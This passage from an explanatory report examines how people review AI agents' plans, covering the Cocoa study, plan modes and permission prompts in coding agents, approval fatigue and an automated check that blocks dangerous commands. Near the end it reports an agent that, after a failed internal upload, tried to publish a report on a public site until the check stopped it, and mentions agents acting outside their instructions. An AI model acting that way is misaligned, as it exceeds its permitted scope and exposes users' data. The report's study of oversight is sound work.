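The first three differences were statistically significant, but those in ease of use and usefulness were not. Researchers felt more in control with Cocoa and corrected more of its results, but the experiment did not show that the outcome was more useful to them. Feng and colleagues interpret the shift away from reading as a sign of more active engagement. It could also mean that people read less before moving on, and the experiment did not independently measure the quality of the work.

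On average, each step returned 12.9 items, such as papers or topics, and people deleted 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues treat the low number of deletions as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise. But people will also leave an irrelevant paper in the list if they don't realise it is irrelevant, just as they will accept a faulty plan if they miss the fault.

In the laboratory, most people handed every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and others because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more of the steps for themselves. These often involved close reading, running experiments or deciding on the main idea of a project. One researcher kept the final step because they did not trust the agent with something that nobody had done before. People apparently need time with an agent to learn which parts of a plan to give it, though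 the seven who agreed to continue may have been the keenest.

### Plan modes in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and change software, are the most widely documented case of people reviewing a language model's plans in daily work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial guide to Anthropic's coding agent, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads the project's files and writes a plan but cannot edit the code until the user approves. This protection is weaker in terminal sessions where the user has turned on a setting that bypasses permission checks.

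The handbook advises people to approve a plan only if it states the intended outcome and what will stay unchanged. The plan should also list every file that will change, the decisions left to the user, the tests, any effects outside the project, and a way to undo the work. A reader can check this list without following the code. For example, a user who asked for a new button colour can see that something is wrong if the plan lists the customer database among the files to change.

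Real plans often lack some of this information. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Of these plans, 54 had sections on the steps to carry out, 46 on the files concerned, 40 on testing, and 26 on design. One project supplied 66 of the 85 plans, so these numbers mostly reflect one team's habits. Still, someone reviewing a plan may have to look for missing information as well as errors.

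*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another agent, whose user can either approve the plan or send it back with comments. If the user sends it back, a separate planning program writes a new version. The agent can also call this program while it works, for example if a failed test reveals a deeper problem.

Some developers use the plan to think through the task before handing over any work. In accounts collected by *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer advises reviewing the plan before the agent does a lot of expensive work on a vague request. Another has the agent write a plan for any difficult feature, then gives it to a second language model for criticism, and reports that this often improves the plan greatly. A second model can catch a missing test, but it can't check the plan against wishes that the developer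 never mentioned. These accounts come from enthusiasts and don't show how common such habits are.

### Refusing plans and refusing commands

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command.

This figure is much better evidence that people pay attention to plans than anything in He and colleagues' experiment, where 79 to 94 percent of the people who only watched trusted each plan. Developers know their own projects, have to live with the result, and can easily reject a plan. But a rejection may mean that the plan was bad, that the user had changed their mind, or that they wanted to add a detail. The figure also doesn't show how many of the accepted plans had faults, or how many people had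 read the plans they accepted.

The refusal rate for single actions is even harder to interpret on its own. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, someone who approves 97 of them may have judged every command correctly. To test whether people would refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired a research firm to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

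The testers knew they were working in a test environment, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Developers on their own computers may be more careful. However, refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Part of that decline could also come from people who click quickly and so see more requests.

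Many users had already stopped approving every action. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had set up a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experience does not seem to make people return to checking each step. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. More experienced users did so more often but did not intervene much more often.

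In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. The check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. In the experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. These figures come from the article announcing the change, which they support. The article omits how often the check or the testers refused harmless commands, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, the gap between the testers' 13.6 percent and the check's 89 percent is too large to assume that the testers' lack of involvement explains all of it.

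With this default, users who want a say before the work starts have to ask for a plan. How well they can use the plan probably depends on what they know about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a language model to rate how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers. An accountant who knows which totals have to match can judge a plan for checking the accounts without being able to write the program. However, the rating depends partly on whether users correct the agent and what they ask it to verify, so some users may have looked more expert because their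 sessions were going well.

### What an approved plan leaves open

In the van's planning model, "drive from the café to the school" is a single action with a definite start, end and duration, so someone who approves the plan knows which actions the planner has chosen, even if the road turns out to be closed. A step in a language-model agent's plan, by contrast, is usually a short instruction in ordinary language, and the agent decides later how to carry it out.

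One of Magentic-UI's example plans has two steps, which are to find the latest papers on a subject and put them in a table. A user who accepts this plan has not decided what counts as the latest, which search terms to use, or how to handle duplicates. In three of Mozannar and colleagues' four tests, half of the plans had no more than two steps. Shorter plans are easier to read, but they leave more of these decisions to the agent.

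Anthropic estimates that users in the Claude Code sessions made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Delegating this work is the reason to use an agent, but it means that a user who reviews the plan checks only a small part of what the agent does.

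An agent can therefore fail even with a sound plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the top rating. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as the route through Japan. In nearly all the others, it could not produce a usable action. At least 108 of the failures came from the Japan trip, so the overall rate depends heavily on one task. Even the most careful reading of that trip's plan would not have prevented those failures.

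The plan can also change while the agent is working, for example because a website is down or a test shows that the problem lies elsewhere. Magentic-UI asks for approval when it replaces the plan, but three of its users wanted to see more clearly what had changed. If an agent shows a complete new plan after an hour of work, the user has to compare it with one they may barely remember. Highlighting the differences, as Krarup and colleagues did with their warehouse plans, would make this easier.

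Agents may also do things that nobody would infer from the plan. Anthropic reports that during its own use of Claude Code, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked it. Someone who had approved the step "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect the agent to try to publish it. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* also describes agents that acted outside their instructions.

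The Perseverance team dealt with a similar problem by approving limits on when each activity could run, rather than a fixed schedule. For a coding agent, the limits could be a list of files it may change and places it may send data. Writing these limits into the plan helps only if the software also enforces them, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction.

Some decisions can't be turned into limits in advance, so the agent has to stop and ask about them. Magentic-UI asks before actions that are hard to undo, and its users mostly agreed that payments belong in that group. But the person also needs to see what they are agreeing to. In the Japan task, people approving actions could see that the agent was about to select "route-1" and then book hotels for it. To object, they had to go back to the list of routes and find the one that took them to the deer park in Nara on 4 October.
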